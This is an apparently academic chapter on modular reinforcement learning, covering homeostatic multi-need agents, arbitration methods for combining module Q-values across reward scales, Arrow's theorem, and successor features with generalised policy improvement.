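Dulberg and colleagues built a grid with four resources, each centred on one corner of a square with sides ten steps long. The amount of each resource falls off quickly away from its centre. The agent starts in the middle of the square, where there is almost none of any resource. At each step it moves in one of four directions and takes in whatever is at its new location. The resources never run out.

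Each resource raises one internal level. All four levels start at 0.5, have a set point of 5 and fall by 0.004 per step. The agent has a single life of 30,000 steps, so it must learn while its levels are falling. It observes its own four levels and the amount of each resource in each cell of the surrounding three-by-three patch, 40 numbers in all.

The monolithic agent was a DQN. The modular agent had four smaller DQNs, one per need, and an arbitrator that summed their Q-values. Each agent had about 1.09 million parameters in total. Unlike the modules in Pac-Boy and Ms. Pac-Man, every module received all 40 inputs, so the modular agent did not benefit from a smaller state.

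Write dᵢ for the distance between level i and its set point. The monolithic agent's reward was the fall in

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

while module i's reward was the fall in

Dᵢ = √(dᵢ⁴) = dᵢ²

Dulberg and colleagues scored both agents by the sum of the four distances, averaged over the second half of life. They first checked that the monolithic agent could reach a range of set points and tuned it for the task. They then gave the modular agent the same settings, including the discount factor of 0.5 that worked best for the monolithic agent. This procedure should, if anything, favour the monolithic agent.

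### Less random movement and a steadier balance

Both agents began by moving at random and gradually cut the share of random moves from 100% to 1%. Dulberg and colleagues varied how long this reduction took, from one step to 10,000. The monolithic agent did better when it took longer. The duration made almost no difference to the modular agent, which matched or beat the best monolithic agents even with a one-step reduction. The modular agent still made about 300 random moves over its lifetime at the 1% rate, but so did the monolithic agent.

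With a 5,000-step period, the modular agents also settled near their set points sooner than the monolithic agents, which overshot at first.

In the last test, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20 halfway through the agents' lives. The agents had never seen such a value before and could no longer change it. The modular agents kept the other three levels in balance, while the monolithic agents let them drift and showed no clear recovery in the remaining 15,000 steps. These curves are averages over 50 agents of each kind, so a few lucky runs do not explain the difference.

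The same researchers extended the work in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), which compares the two designs across various simulated environments. The modular agents coped better when the environment changed during learning, and continued to maintain homeostasis as the number of conflicting needs grew. The paper attributes both results to exploration that arises within the agent and to a more efficient representation of the task.

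Representation could matter more as needs are added. Suppose an agent distinguishes ten levels of each need. With four needs, a monolithic value function may have to distinguish 10,000 combinations at every location. A Q-learning module computes values as if it will control every later action, so it only has to distinguish the ten levels of its own need, which makes 40 levels across the four modules. With eight needs, the numbers are 100 million and 80. Each module's network still has to learn which inputs to ignore, but the function it has to fit is much simpler.

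*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of homeostatic rewards, marks the 2023 study as one of outstanding interest and concludes from it that separate learners improve efficiency in complex environments. Gutkin helped create the theory the study builds on, so this reading is well informed but not an independent test.

### How competition could produce exploration

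Dulberg and colleagues suggest that one module's exploitation serves as exploration for the others. Suppose the agent has found food but not water. While the food level is low, the food module's values differ strongly between moves and dominate the sum. As the level approaches its set point, further food brings less reward and then negative reward. The food module's values no longer favour staying, so the other modules' values determine where the agent goes. The agent may then pass through places that the food module's values would never have led it to, and the food module learns from those steps too.

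This requires off-policy learning, because each module has to learn its own best behaviour from journeys made for another purpose. It also requires rewards that fade as a need is met. In the two-goal bandit the rewards did not fade, and the stronger goal dominated the learning. If food always gave the same reward, the food module could keep the agent in one corner, and the water module would learn very little.

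The monolithic agent's reward fades in the same way, though, so fading alone can't explain the difference. The remaining explanation, a hypothesis in the 2022 paper, is that modules that rate different moves highest send the agent to more varied places. The moves a DQN rates highest also change often during training simply because its parameters change, and four networks may produce more or less of this accidental variety than one. Training a monolithic agent on the modular agent's recorded experience could help separate the explanations. If it then did as well as the modular agent, the advantage would lie in the data the modular agent collected; if not, separate rewards or separate networks would be the likelier cause.

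Evidence from a single learner suggests that homeostatic rewards do not produce exploration by themselves. Metoyer used PPO to train an agent in a small grid of rooms, rewarding it for completing a task and for relieving three needs by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. The homeostatic reward appeared to help exploration, but picking up the key and opening the door were also steps towards the goal. The benefit disappeared once Metoyer controlled for the rewards on those steps. The agent had no modules, so this experiment doesn't contradict Dulberg and colleagues, and it makes competition between modules a more plausible source of their result.

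### Two agents with different objectives

The biggest problem with the 2022 comparison is that the modules' rewards don't add up to the monolithic agent's reward. The modules' rewards add up to the fall in d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄², while the monolithic agent's reward is the fall in √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴). These quantities differ whenever more than one need is unmet, so the equality between weighted rewards and weighted values doesn't apply.

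The table lists the reward each agent receives when one level moves one unit closer to its set point. The score used to judge the agents improves by the same amount in every row.

| Situation | Monolithic reward | Modules' rewards, added up |
|---|---|---|
| All four levels are 4.5 short, and one rises | 3.35 | 8 |
| One level is 4 short and another 1 short; the worse one rises | 6.98 | 7 |
| The same levels, but the better one rises | 0.03 | 1 |
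| One level is 1 short and rises; the rest are at 5 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but the fourth level is stuck at 20 | 0.002 | 1 |

In the second and third rows, the monolithic agent earns over 200 times as much reward for helping the worse need as for helping the better one. The ratio is 7 to 1 for the modules and 1 to 1 for the score used to compare the agents. The modular agent therefore trained on rewards closer to that score.

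The last row is relevant to the clamping test. Dulberg and colleagues note that a fixed level contributes no reward because it never changes. That is true of the fourth module, whose reward becomes zero while the other three are unaffected. In the monolithic formula, however, the fixed level stays under the square root and shrinks the reward for improving the others. Its distance of 15 contributes 15⁴ = 50,625, so bringing another level from 4 to 5 earns only √50,626 − √50,625 ≈ 0.002, about 1/450 of what it earned before the clamp.

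An agent that receives almost no reward for its remaining needs is unlikely to recover. The unfamiliar input of 20 may have caused some of the initial disturbance, but all four modules received that input too. Based on the published formula, the square root could largely explain the lack of recovery, and a monolithic agent with a different reward might have performed much better.

The square root makes a severe need reduce the value of anything that doesn't relieve it. Yoshida and colleagues list this damping among the properties of homeostatic rewards, and researchers have observed this kind of competition between needs in animals. When each module tracks only one need, the square root and the fourth power reduce to a plain square, and the damping disappears. The modular agent therefore lacks a feature that the theory was meant to explain, which matters if the agent is used to model animals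 or people.

The formulas' effect on the exploration result is less clear. The monolithic formula gives a large reward for relieving the worst need, which should encourage the agent to find resources it lacks, but very little for relieving any other need. A monolithic agent that is desperate for food and passes some water learns almost nothing about the water, while a water module learns as much as it would at any other time. So the benefit of learning about one resource while seeking another may depend partly on the reward formula.

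If the monolithic agent's reward used squares instead of fourth powers and had no square root, it would equal the sum of the modules' rewards at every step. Any remaining gap would have to come from the separate networks, the separate training signals or the way the modules evaluate later actions.

### A short horizon

Because the modules learn by Q-learning, a high discount factor could trap the agent in attractors. The discount factor of 0.5 weakens this effect. It equals the limit that Laroche and colleagues derived for four moves when one of them may leave the agent in place. However, their proof doesn't cover the negative rewards that falling levels produce here.

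With a discount factor of 0.5, about 97% of the weight in the total reward is on the drive over the next five steps. Neighbouring resources are ten steps apart, and only a thousandth of the weight is on the drive more than ten steps ahead. The modules' conflicting plans for distant corners therefore hardly affect the sum.

Dulberg and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.5 because it suited the monolithic agent, and they compared the designs only at this value. It also happened to protect the modular agent from a problem seen in Pac-Boy, where egocentric modules were near-optimal at 0.4 but stood still at 0.9. The modular agent's advantage may therefore not carry over to tasks that require planning far ahead.

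The low discount factor worked partly because the task gives the agent plenty of time. Without any food, a level takes 1,250 steps to fall from 5 to 0, while a full tour of the four corners takes 40. An agent that wanders the grid with little planning can therefore still meet its needs in time. A robot that had to leave for its charger long before its battery ran out could not rely on such a short horizon.

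### Four networks against one

The modular agent also had four networks, and an agent can benefit from several networks even if they all learn from the same reward. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes groups of value functions as a promising way for an agent to adapt to new conditions without losing what it has learned. One such method trains several value functions on different samples of the same experience, which reduces interference between tasks.

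*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (2024) also found an advantage for modular agents. When navigation tasks changed after training, undivided agents generalised worse than modular ones, even with ten times as much training, although the study divided only the network and did not split the reward.

Matching the total number of parameters doesn't control for this. A better control would be four networks that all learn from the combined reward, with their values added in the same way. If such an agent also needed little random movement and recovered from the clamped level, the separate rewards would not be the cause. Some independent evidence suggests that separate rewards help. In the fruit task of van Seijen and colleagues, the same network did better when each output learned from its own reward. But that task had no recurring needs and didn't test recovery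 from a change.

### Later work on homeostatic agents

Research since 2023 has extended the idea but has not repeated the original comparison. A single learner can also manage several needs. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) trained a single agent to manage two resources with different set points, along with fatigue from movement and from lack of sleep. Time ran continuously, so the agent's levels kept changing even while it rested. They reject telling the agent which need has priority, and their agent learned from a single overall drive when to walk, eat or rest. The monolithic agent's poor performance in the clamping test therefore does not show that single learners perform poorly in general.

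*Reward Bases* (2024) describes a model that learns a separate value function for each type of reward and accounts for needs in the arbitrator, which weights each value by the strength of the matching drive. The model takes these drive strengths as given. The paper suggests that the brain could set each weight in proportion to how far the resource's level is below its set point. The weight on salt would then be positive when an animal has too little salt and negative when it has too much. The modules of Dulberg and colleagues instead receive the levels as inputs, so they have to learn from experience how the value of a resource changes with need. Weighting by current need would change behaviour as soon as the need changed, but would not account for how the need will change during a long journey.

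*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025) uses a similar arrangement to model human behaviour. Two learners run in parallel, one for money and one for an internal reward, and the model chooses actions using a weighted sum of their Q-values. Of the internal rewards the researchers tried, novelty matched people's behaviour best. This model has a module solely for exploration, whereas Dulberg and colleagues hoped exploration would arise from needs the agent already had. People may explore in both ways.

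Homeostatic rewards can also fail when the agent has a way to satisfy its needs without doing the task. This weakness could not appear in the four-resource grid, where each need had only one remedy. Metoyer gave the agent in the grid of rooms an extra action that reset all its needs and did nothing else. In one task, where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, 71 of 80 training runs succeeded without this action and only 2 of 80 with it.

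The combined reward favoured success over giving up. Its formula caps what an agent can earn from its needs at its starting drive, here 0.75. In all 200 layouts of each task that Metoyer checked, at least one successful route earned more than any failed attempt could. The learner didn't find such routes, and its policy stayed close to random. A random policy already uses the reset about every seventh step, which may have left little more relief to gain from learning. A penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset restored success in every run. A bounded reward for one goal can thus still prevent an agent from learning another, even when the best policy under their sum achieves both.

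Dulberg and colleagues combine the needs with a plain sum, which they call a simple heuristic. Equal weights were the natural choice in the 2022 grid because all four needs had the same starting level, set point and rate of depletion. Nobody had to decide how to weigh a degree of body temperature against a litre of water, for example. They suggest that another learner could adjust the weight of each need over time. Other researchers are also working on the arbitrator. Mahajan's doctoral thesis, *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (2025), proposes a way to combine several value functions optimally in a restricted class of problems, and tests it with priorities that change.

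## Modules whose values are on different scales

Equal weights worked for the four matching needs in Dulberg and colleagues' grid, but modules written by different people have no common unit of reward. One programmer may give a food module a reward of 1 for a meal, while another gives a safety module a penalty of 1,000 for meeting a predator. Adding the modules' values can then produce bad behaviour, even if each module works well alone.

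### Doubling one module's reward

Suppose an agent at a junction can go left or right. Module A values left at 1.0 and right at 0.2, and module B values them at 0.3 and 0.9. The sums are 1.3 for left and 1.1 for right, so the agent goes left. If B's programmer doubles its reward, B's values become 0.6 and 1.8. B still values right more than left, but the sums are now 1.6 and 2.0, so the agent goes right instead. Any multiplier above 4/3 has this effect, because A's values differ by 0.8 and B's original values differ by only 0.6.

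Halving B's weight would cancel the change, but the designer has to know about it first, and watching module B would not reveal it because the module behaves the same at every scale. An arbitrator makes the weights easier to change but no easier to choose, because for a fixed policy, weighting the values gives the same result as weighting the rewards. Either way, the designer must make the same judgement, such as how many parcels a breakdown is worth.

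Values can be harder to weigh than rewards because they also depend on the discount factor γ. If a fruit worth 1 is d steps away, a step towards it is worth γᵈ⁻¹(1 − γ²) more than a step away. At six steps, this difference is 0.112 with γ = 0.9 and 0.019 with γ = 0.99. At fifty steps, it is 0.001 with γ = 0.9 and 0.012 with γ = 0.99. If two modules have identical rewards but use these two discount factors, the one with γ = 0.9 has about six times as much influence as the other at six steps and less than a tenth as much at fifty, so no single weight can correct the imbalance at both distances.

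### The module with the most to lose

Humphrys's 1997 thesis, *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, criticizes earlier ways of choosing between goals for relying on weighted sums, which designers tuned by hand until the results looked fair. In *W-learning* (1995), Humphrys had proposed that modules compete instead. Each module suggests its preferred action with a strength W, and the robot executes the suggestion with the largest W.

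The simplest choice for W is the Q-value of the suggested action. But a module that expects a high return whatever happens would then win control it doesn't need. The gap between the module's best and worst actions is a better measure, though still imperfect, because the other modules may be suggesting something harmless. W-learning therefore estimates what each module actually loses when the robot follows another one. If module i suggested action aᵢ and the robot did something else, the update is

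Wᵢ ← (1 − η) Wᵢ + η [ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ maxᵦ Qᵢ(s′, b)) ]

The bracketed term is the return the module expected minus its estimate of the return after the other action. The winner's W stays fixed. If it were updated too, it would sink towards zero, since the winner loses nothing, and the winning module would keep changing.

Suppose both strengths start at zero at the junction and B has control first. The robot goes right, A's strength rises towards 0.8, and A takes control. B's strength then rises to only 0.6, so A keeps control and the robot goes left. If B's reward doubles, its potential loss becomes 1.2 and B ends up in control. With two modules and two actions, W-learning started this way always agrees with the plain sum because both compare the same two differences, so it is just as sensitive to scale.

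The methods choose different actions when there is a compromise. If the agent could also go straight on, with a value of 0.7 for both modules, summing the values would select that action, with a total of 1.4. W-learning would still go left, because it only executes the action with the highest value for one of the modules.

With three modules, the result can depend on which one starts in control. In an example from Humphrys, module 1 loses 3 when module 2 is in control, module 2 loses 9 when module 3 is in control, and there are no other losses. If module 2 starts in control, module 1 takes over and stays in control. If module 3 starts, module 2 takes over with a strength of 9, which module 1 can never match, so module 1 keeps losing 3. A plain sum would always have picked module 1's action, because it causes the others no loss.

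The update also assumes that the robot will follow the module from the next step onwards, so it underestimates the module's loss when the robot overrides it many times in a row.

Humphrys left the strengths unscaled on purpose. A module with a penalty of 10 for a visible predator should win more often than one with a penalty of 0.1, and the designer can express priorities by choosing the sizes of rewards and penalties. Humphrys searched for good reward scales with a genetic algorithm, which built robots from many sets of reward functions, let them learn, scored their behaviour and bred from the best. The trade-off between food and predators then depended on how the algorithm scored the robots.

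### One vote per module

An arbitrator that counts votes is unaffected by scale, because each module votes for its highest-valued action, and multiplying all its values by the same positive number doesn't change which action that is. Under this rule, A and B tie at the junction.

Voting becomes a problem when a third module, C, values left at 0.50 and right at 0.51. Right then wins by two votes to one, although C values the two almost equally and the sum favours left by 1.80 to 1.61. Right would still win if A valued it at −1,000 because of a cliff.

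One remedy is to give more weight to the votes of modules with more at stake. Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, describes a method by Zhang, Song and Ballard that weights each module's vote by the standard deviation of its values in the current state. The standard deviation is 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, so left wins. Doubling B's reward raises its standard deviation to 0.6 and right wins, so the result again depends on the scale of the rewards.

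Dividing each module's values by their spread also removes the scale, much as normalising rewards within a group of answers does in language-model training. But with only two actions, dividing by the spread in the current state turns the values back into votes. Dividing by the largest difference between action values in any state keeps more information. Suppose that difference is 1 for A and 3 for B. At the junction, the scaled difference between the two actions is then 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and doubling B's reward changes neither number. However, this rule gives every module's most important decisions the same weight, even if one module delivers parcels and the other prevents collisions.

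*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes the same problem for moral theories. A theory that measures outcomes in "micro-utils" would outweigh one that uses "utils", and it is unclear what common scale could fit theories as different as utilitarianism and duty-based ethics. The paper suggests that designers may sometimes find it easier to set each reward's "proportional say" than a linear weight, though they would still have to decide the proportions.

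Another option is to multiply the modules' values. The products at the junction are 0.30 for left and 0.18 for right. Doubling B's reward doubles both products, so left still has the larger one. However, adding 1 to both of A's values changes the products to 0.60 and 1.08, which makes right's larger. Such constants are as arbitrary as scale, because in a task that never ends, an extra reward of 0.1 on every step adds 1 to every value at γ = 0.9 and leaves the module's behaviour unchanged.

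| Arbitrator | Original values | B's values doubled | 1 added to both of A's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Left | Right | Left |
| W-learning | Left | Right | Left |
| One vote each | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Votes weighted by spread | Left | Right | Left |
| Product | Left | Left | Right |

### Arrow's theorem and comparable values

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argued that no arbitrator can solve this problem in general. They distinguish modules that share a goal from modules whose goals may conflict, and consider conflicting goals more realistic. An agent made of conflicting modules resembles a society, so choosing its action falls under social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into a group decision.

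Their argument relies on a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem. The table lists the five conditions as Simpkins and Isbell restate them, except for independence, which is given in its usual form. It also shows which conditions two arbitrators meet when there are three or more actions.

| Condition | Requirement | Sum of values | Majority vote on each pair of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works for any set of modules | Yes | No |
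| Unanimity | If every module prefers one action, the agent takes it | Yes | Yes |
| Independence | The ranking of two actions does not depend on a third | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | Multiplying a module's values changes nothing | No | Yes |
| Non-dictatorship | No module always gets its way | Yes | Yes |

Majority voting fails because its pairwise results can form a cycle, leaving no winner. Suppose one module ranks the actions left, straight, right, another ranks them straight, right, left, and a third ranks them right, left, straight. Then left beats straight, straight beats right, and right beats left, each by two votes to one.

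*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) also states the theorem for three or more alternatives, so the theorem doesn't apply to the junction, which has only two actions. If there are no ties, a majority vote there meets all five conditions, but it still lets module C decide even though C is nearly indifferent. None of the conditions requires the arbitrator to consider how much is at stake for each module, which is what a designer would most want it to do.

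The impossibility result depends on scale invariance. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains that Arrow's original theorem takes only rankings as input. Q-values contain more information than rankings, but scale invariance prevents the arbitrator from using them to compare one module with another. If a unit of value means the same in every module, there is no reason to impose this condition. Doubling B's reward then means that B's goal matters twice as much, and the agent's choice should change. Without scale invariance, the impossibility result no longer holds, because the plain sum meets the other four conditions.

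Scale invariance as worded in the table is also slightly too weak to prove the result, because the product rule meets all five conditions when all values are positive. The theorem applies if the arbitrator must also be unaffected by constants added to a module's values.

Comparable values can still be weighted in different ways, and the theorems that support adding them do not determine the weights. Harsanyi showed that, under standard assumptions about rational choice, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a counterpart for reinforcement learning.

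The argument by Bhat and colleagues therefore matters most when nobody has put the rewards into a common unit. Simpkins and Isbell point out that in every earlier application of modular reinforcement learning, a single team wrote all the modules and could align their scales. Even then, aligning them takes judgement, as with the ghost multiplier in Ms. Pac-Man. The bidding modules in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* avoid the problem because their objectives all belong to one family, such as reaching a given place. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) similarly argues that when a reward model is trained on several people's judgements, any way of combining those judgements gives up one of Arrow's conditions, and that designers usually leave the choice implicit.

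### An arbitrator with its own reward

Simpkins and Isbell wanted programmers to be able to write modules separately and combine them without changing them, as they do with ordinary software components. Bhat and colleagues had suggested a "benevolent dictator", a module that makes the final choice, but had not specified how it would choose. Simpkins and Isbell turned this module into a learner called Arbi-Q.

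The arbitrator in Arbi-Q learns from its own reward which module should choose the agent's action. At each step, it picks the module to which it assigns the highest value in the current state, except when it explores at random. That module picks an action, usually the one with its highest Q-value, and the agent executes it. The arbitrator then uses Sarsa to update the value of picking that module in that state, and every module updates its own Q-values from its own reward. The arbitrator never uses the modules' Q-values, so their scale can't affect which module it picks.

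Humphrys described a similar, earlier scheme by Lin from 1993 and objected that someone has to design a reward for the whole task, which can be as hard as designing one for a monolithic agent.

Simpkins and Isbell tested Arbi-Q on their rabbit. The rabbit's food module gets a reward of 1 for eating and −0.1 on all other steps. Its wolf module gets −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 on all other steps. The arbitrator gets 1 for food, 0 for the wolf and 0.5 for an uneventful step. Simpkins and Isbell also use the arbitrator's rewards as the score for comparing agents.

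Simpkins works through a position in which the wolf stands directly between the rabbit and the food, to the rabbit's right. The values look two steps ahead, and a safe step earns the wolf module 0.5 instead of 0.1. (The thesis prints 0.72 where the table has 0.62, which doesn't change the outcome.)

| | Right, into the wolf | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Food module | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Wolf module | −0.4 | 0.95 |
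| Sum | 0.4 | 1.57 |
| Sum with the food reward multiplied by 10 | 7.6 | 7.15 |

With the larger food reward, the summed agent walks into the wolf, as it would with any multiplier above 7.5. Arbi-Q's arbitrator gives a value of 0.5 to picking the food module and 0.95 to picking the wolf module, whatever the modules' scales, so the rabbit goes left.

### Tests with mismatched scales

In the experiment, Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's reward by 10. Summed Sarsa then settled at a clearly lower score. The change did not affect Arbi-Q, which scored about as well as summed Sarsa had with matching scales. Arbi-Q did equally well with Q-learning modules, whose inflated values can distort a sum. It needs only each module's highest-valued action, which a Q-learning module can supply.

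Arbi-Q did less well in a later test. In *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021) compared arbitrators on a similar rabbit task, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert, using deep Q-learning modules. Arbi-Q was again unaffected by scale, but it learned slowly and ended with a poor policy at every scale they tried. Gupta and colleagues also noticed that Simpkins and Isbell had drawn their two sets of learning curves with different horizontal axes. On a common axis, the curves would have shown Arbi-Q learning orders of magnitude more slowly than summed Sarsa.

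Gupta and colleagues blame the lack of compromise between modules. In their rabbit task, the predator is nearly always close behind. The rabbit ignores the predator and may die if the food module has control, and it ignores the food if the predator module has control. Simpkins and Isbell had listed as a limitation that the best action overall may not be the highest-valued action for any single module.

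Their own method, GRACIAS, goes back to adding Q-values but learns the weights. In each state, the arbitrator gives every module a weight between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the action with the largest weighted sum of Q-values. An actor-critic method adjusts the weights to increase a reward for the whole task. If a module's reward doubles, the arbitrator can learn to halve that module's weight.

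With mismatched scales, GRACIAS learned faster than the other methods on all three tasks and reached good policies. But Gupta and colleagues deliberately chose scales on which the plain sum did badly. When they searched for scales that suited the sum, it did well on the rabbit task and learned slightly faster than GRACIAS at first, since it had no weights to learn. On Qbert, the sum still failed after long training. They suspect that the modules' importance changes too much between states for any fixed weights to work.

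### Where the trade-off went

Simpkins and Isbell call writing the arbitrator's reward a small cost. But in their experiment, that reward already contains the answer to the weighting problem. Unless the rabbit meets the wolf and the food on the same step,

arbitrator's reward = 0.5 + (food module's reward + wolf module's reward) / 2.2

An uneventful step gives the modules −0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 0, so the arbitrator gets 0.5. A meal gives them 1.1 in total, and the arbitrator gets 1. Meeting the wolf gives them −1.1 in total, and the arbitrator gets 0. Because the task never ends, neither the constant nor the division affects which policy is best. The arbitrator therefore has the same objective as the equally weighted sum of the original rewards.

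When the researchers multiplied the wolf module's reward by 10, one meeting with the wolf cancelled out ten meals in the summed agent's reward, but still only one meal in the score. Summed Sarsa did worse because it was optimizing a different objective from the one used to judge it, while Arbi-Q was learning from the score itself. The experiment therefore shows that Arbi-Q can use modules with unknown scales, but not that it can discover how to trade food against safety.

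Designers who give the arbitrator a reward must therefore still weigh the goals against each other, but they no longer have to find out what a unit of value means inside somebody else's module. They have to decide how many meals make up for one meeting with the wolf, and anyone can observe meals and meetings. This weighting can stay the same when a programmer replaces the wolf module. It has to change when someone adds a module for a new goal, such as finding a mate, because an arbitrator whose reward ignores mates would pick that module only by accident. Simpkins and Isbell suggest treating the arbitrator's reward like the score in a video game, but admit that writing it is not straightforward. Designers can also make all the mistakes here that they made with driving rewards.

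Once a reward for the whole task exists, a monolithic agent could learn from it directly. Arbi-Q has only a modest advantage over such an agent when its arbitrator sees the full state. With 15,625 states and four moves, the monolithic agent's table has 62,500 entries. Arbi-Q with two modules needs 36,250, of which 31,250 are for the arbitrator and 5,000 for the modules. The saving disappears with four or more modules, so an agent with a module for every pellet in Ms. Pac-Man would need a far larger table than a monolithic one.

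In tests by Gupta and colleagues, a monolithic deep Q-learner trained on the overall reward eventually performed about as well as GRACIAS, but it took longer and couldn't use already trained skills. GRACIAS learned even faster when one of its modules was already trained.

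## Reusing value functions when the weights change

Trained modules are most useful if they still work after someone changes the goals' weights. But the summed values of Q-learning modules can be too high, and the values of Sarsa modules still describe the old policy. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) proposed storing several complete policies, along with each policy's values for every goal. When the weights change, the agent rescores the stored policies and combines them without first learning new values. This works as long as only the rewards change, and not how the world responds to the agent's actions.

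### Scoring an old policy under new weights

Suppose the reward for a step is a weighted sum of features, Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ, where each feature φᵢ measures something that may matter, such as a delivered parcel. The successor features of stored policy j are the expected discounted amounts of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy j:

ψⱼ(s, a) = E[ φ(0) + γ φ(1) + γ² φ(2) + … ]

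Here φ(k) is the list of features k steps from now, so ψⱼ is a list too, with one number per feature. The policy's Q-value under any weights w is then a dot product:

Qⱼ(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ ψⱼᵢ(s, a) = w · ψⱼ(s, a)

This is the equality between weighted rewards and weighted values for a fixed policy. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* that if the features are the goals' own rewards, the successor features are ordinary Q-values, one per goal. The term "successor features" comes from Peter Dayan's 1993 "successor representation", which predicts how often an agent will visit each state.

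A feature can be something the agent doesn't currently want. In *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) give the example of a commuter whose route has a length of 4 and passes a café with three-star coffee and five-star food. With weights of −1.5 for length, 1 for coffee and 0 for food, the route is worth −6 + 3 = −3. When the commuter is hungry and food also has a weight of 1, the commuter can calculate that the same route is worth 2 without walking it again.

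An agent learns successor features with the usual updates for Q-values, using each feature in place of the reward. If it isn't given the new weights, it can estimate them by regressing the rewards it receives on the features, which is much easier than learning values from scratch.

### Generalised policy improvement

The agent could simply follow the stored policy with the highest score, but it can often do better by choosing again at every step. Under generalised policy improvement, it takes the action a with the largest

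maxⱼ Qⱼ(s, a)

For each action, the agent estimates how much reward it would earn by taking that action and then following the best single stored policy. It repeats this in the next state, where a different policy may be best. The hungry commuter, for instance, would do best to visit café A, then café B, then the office. None of the three known routes does this, but one goes straight to café A, and another reaches it through a park and continues to café B. The commuter starts on the first route and switches to the second at café A.

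Barreto and colleagues proved in 2016 that the combined policy is never worse than any stored policy, apart from the effect of errors in the values. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the combined policy's own value Q satisfies

Q(s, a) ≥ maxⱼ Qⱼ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

for every state and action, where the Qⱼ on the right are the true values.

To see why, suppose first that the estimates are exact, and write M(s, a) for the largest Qⱼ(s, a). If action a leads to state s′, the combined policy picks the action b with the largest M(s′, b). This is at least as large as the value of whatever policy j would have done there, so

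E[ R + γ maxᵦ M(s′, b) ] ≥ E[ R + γ Qⱼ(s′, policy j's action) ] = Qⱼ(s, a)

The left-hand side is the value of taking a, letting the combined policy choose the next action, and then following the best stored policy. It is at least M(s, a), because the inequality holds for every j. The same argument applies to a second choice by the combined policy, a third, and so on. Each extra choice never lowers the value, and in the limit the agent follows the combined policy forever.

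With inexact estimates, the loss can be up to (1 + γ)ε at the first comparison, γ times as much at the next, and so on, for a total of (1 + γ)ε / (1 − γ). Adding the error of ε in the estimates gives 2ε / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 20 times the error. Taking the largest of many estimates also tends to select those that are too high. In their experiments, Barreto and colleagues therefore kept correcting whichever stored policy had given the largest estimate.

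### Two good endings and a compromise

A small example shows how this differs from adding up modules' values. Suppose there are two goals, each with a weight of 1, and γ = 0.9. At the start, the agent can end the episode with a reward of 10 for goal 1 and 0 for goal 2, written (10, 0), or with (0, 10). It can also move to a second state, where it can end the episode with (6, 6) or go back to the start. Moving between the two states earns nothing. The best plan is to move to the second state and end the episode there, which is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8.

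A Q-learning module for goal 1 computes its values as if the agent will take the (10, 0) ending. In the second state, it assigns 9 to going back and only 6 to the compromise, so it assigns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 to the first step. The module for goal 2 assigns the same values to these moves because it computes them as if the agent will take the ending that favors goal 2. The summed values are 16.2 for the first step and 18 for going back, both higher than for any ending. The agent is therefore caught in an attractor, moving back and forth forever without earning any reward.

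If the agent instead stores two policies, each the best for a different goal, both would go back from the second state. Their successor features for the first step are therefore (8.1, 0) and (0, 8.1). The step is worth 8.1 under either policy, so the agent takes one of the endings worth 10.

| Action | Sum of the modules' values | Best stored policy | True best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: take (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
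| Start: step to the second state | 16.2 | 8.1 | 10.8 |
| Second state: take (6, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second state: go back | 18 | 9 | 9.72 |

The true value lies between the other two if no weight is negative. Generalised policy improvement scores an action by a single policy that the agent could follow, so its estimate never combines incompatible futures. The estimate may be too low, but the agent earns at least as much as its best stored policy would. With exact values, the agent therefore can't cycle forever here.

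However, the agent gets 10 when it could have had 10.8. If it began in the second state, it would take the compromise, since 12 is more than 9. It doesn't go there from the start state because its estimate of that step's value assumes that it will follow a stored policy afterwards, and both stored policies would go back. Similarly, without a stored route that connects café A to café B, the commuter would never visit one after the other.

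One remedy is to evaluate the combined policy and store it too. This policy takes the compromise in the second state, so its successor features for the first step are (5.4, 5.4), worth 10.8, and the agent now takes the step. But this requires more learning, which the method was meant to avoid when the weights change.

The missing compromise matters only when the weights are nearly equal. If they add up to 1, the compromise is worth 5.4 whatever they are, and the better of the other endings is worth ten times the larger weight. The compromise is therefore best only when goal 1 has between 46% and 54% of the weight. A second theorem by Barreto and colleagues makes a related point in general. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weights, the loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

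2/(1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ × distance to the nearest stored weights + ε)

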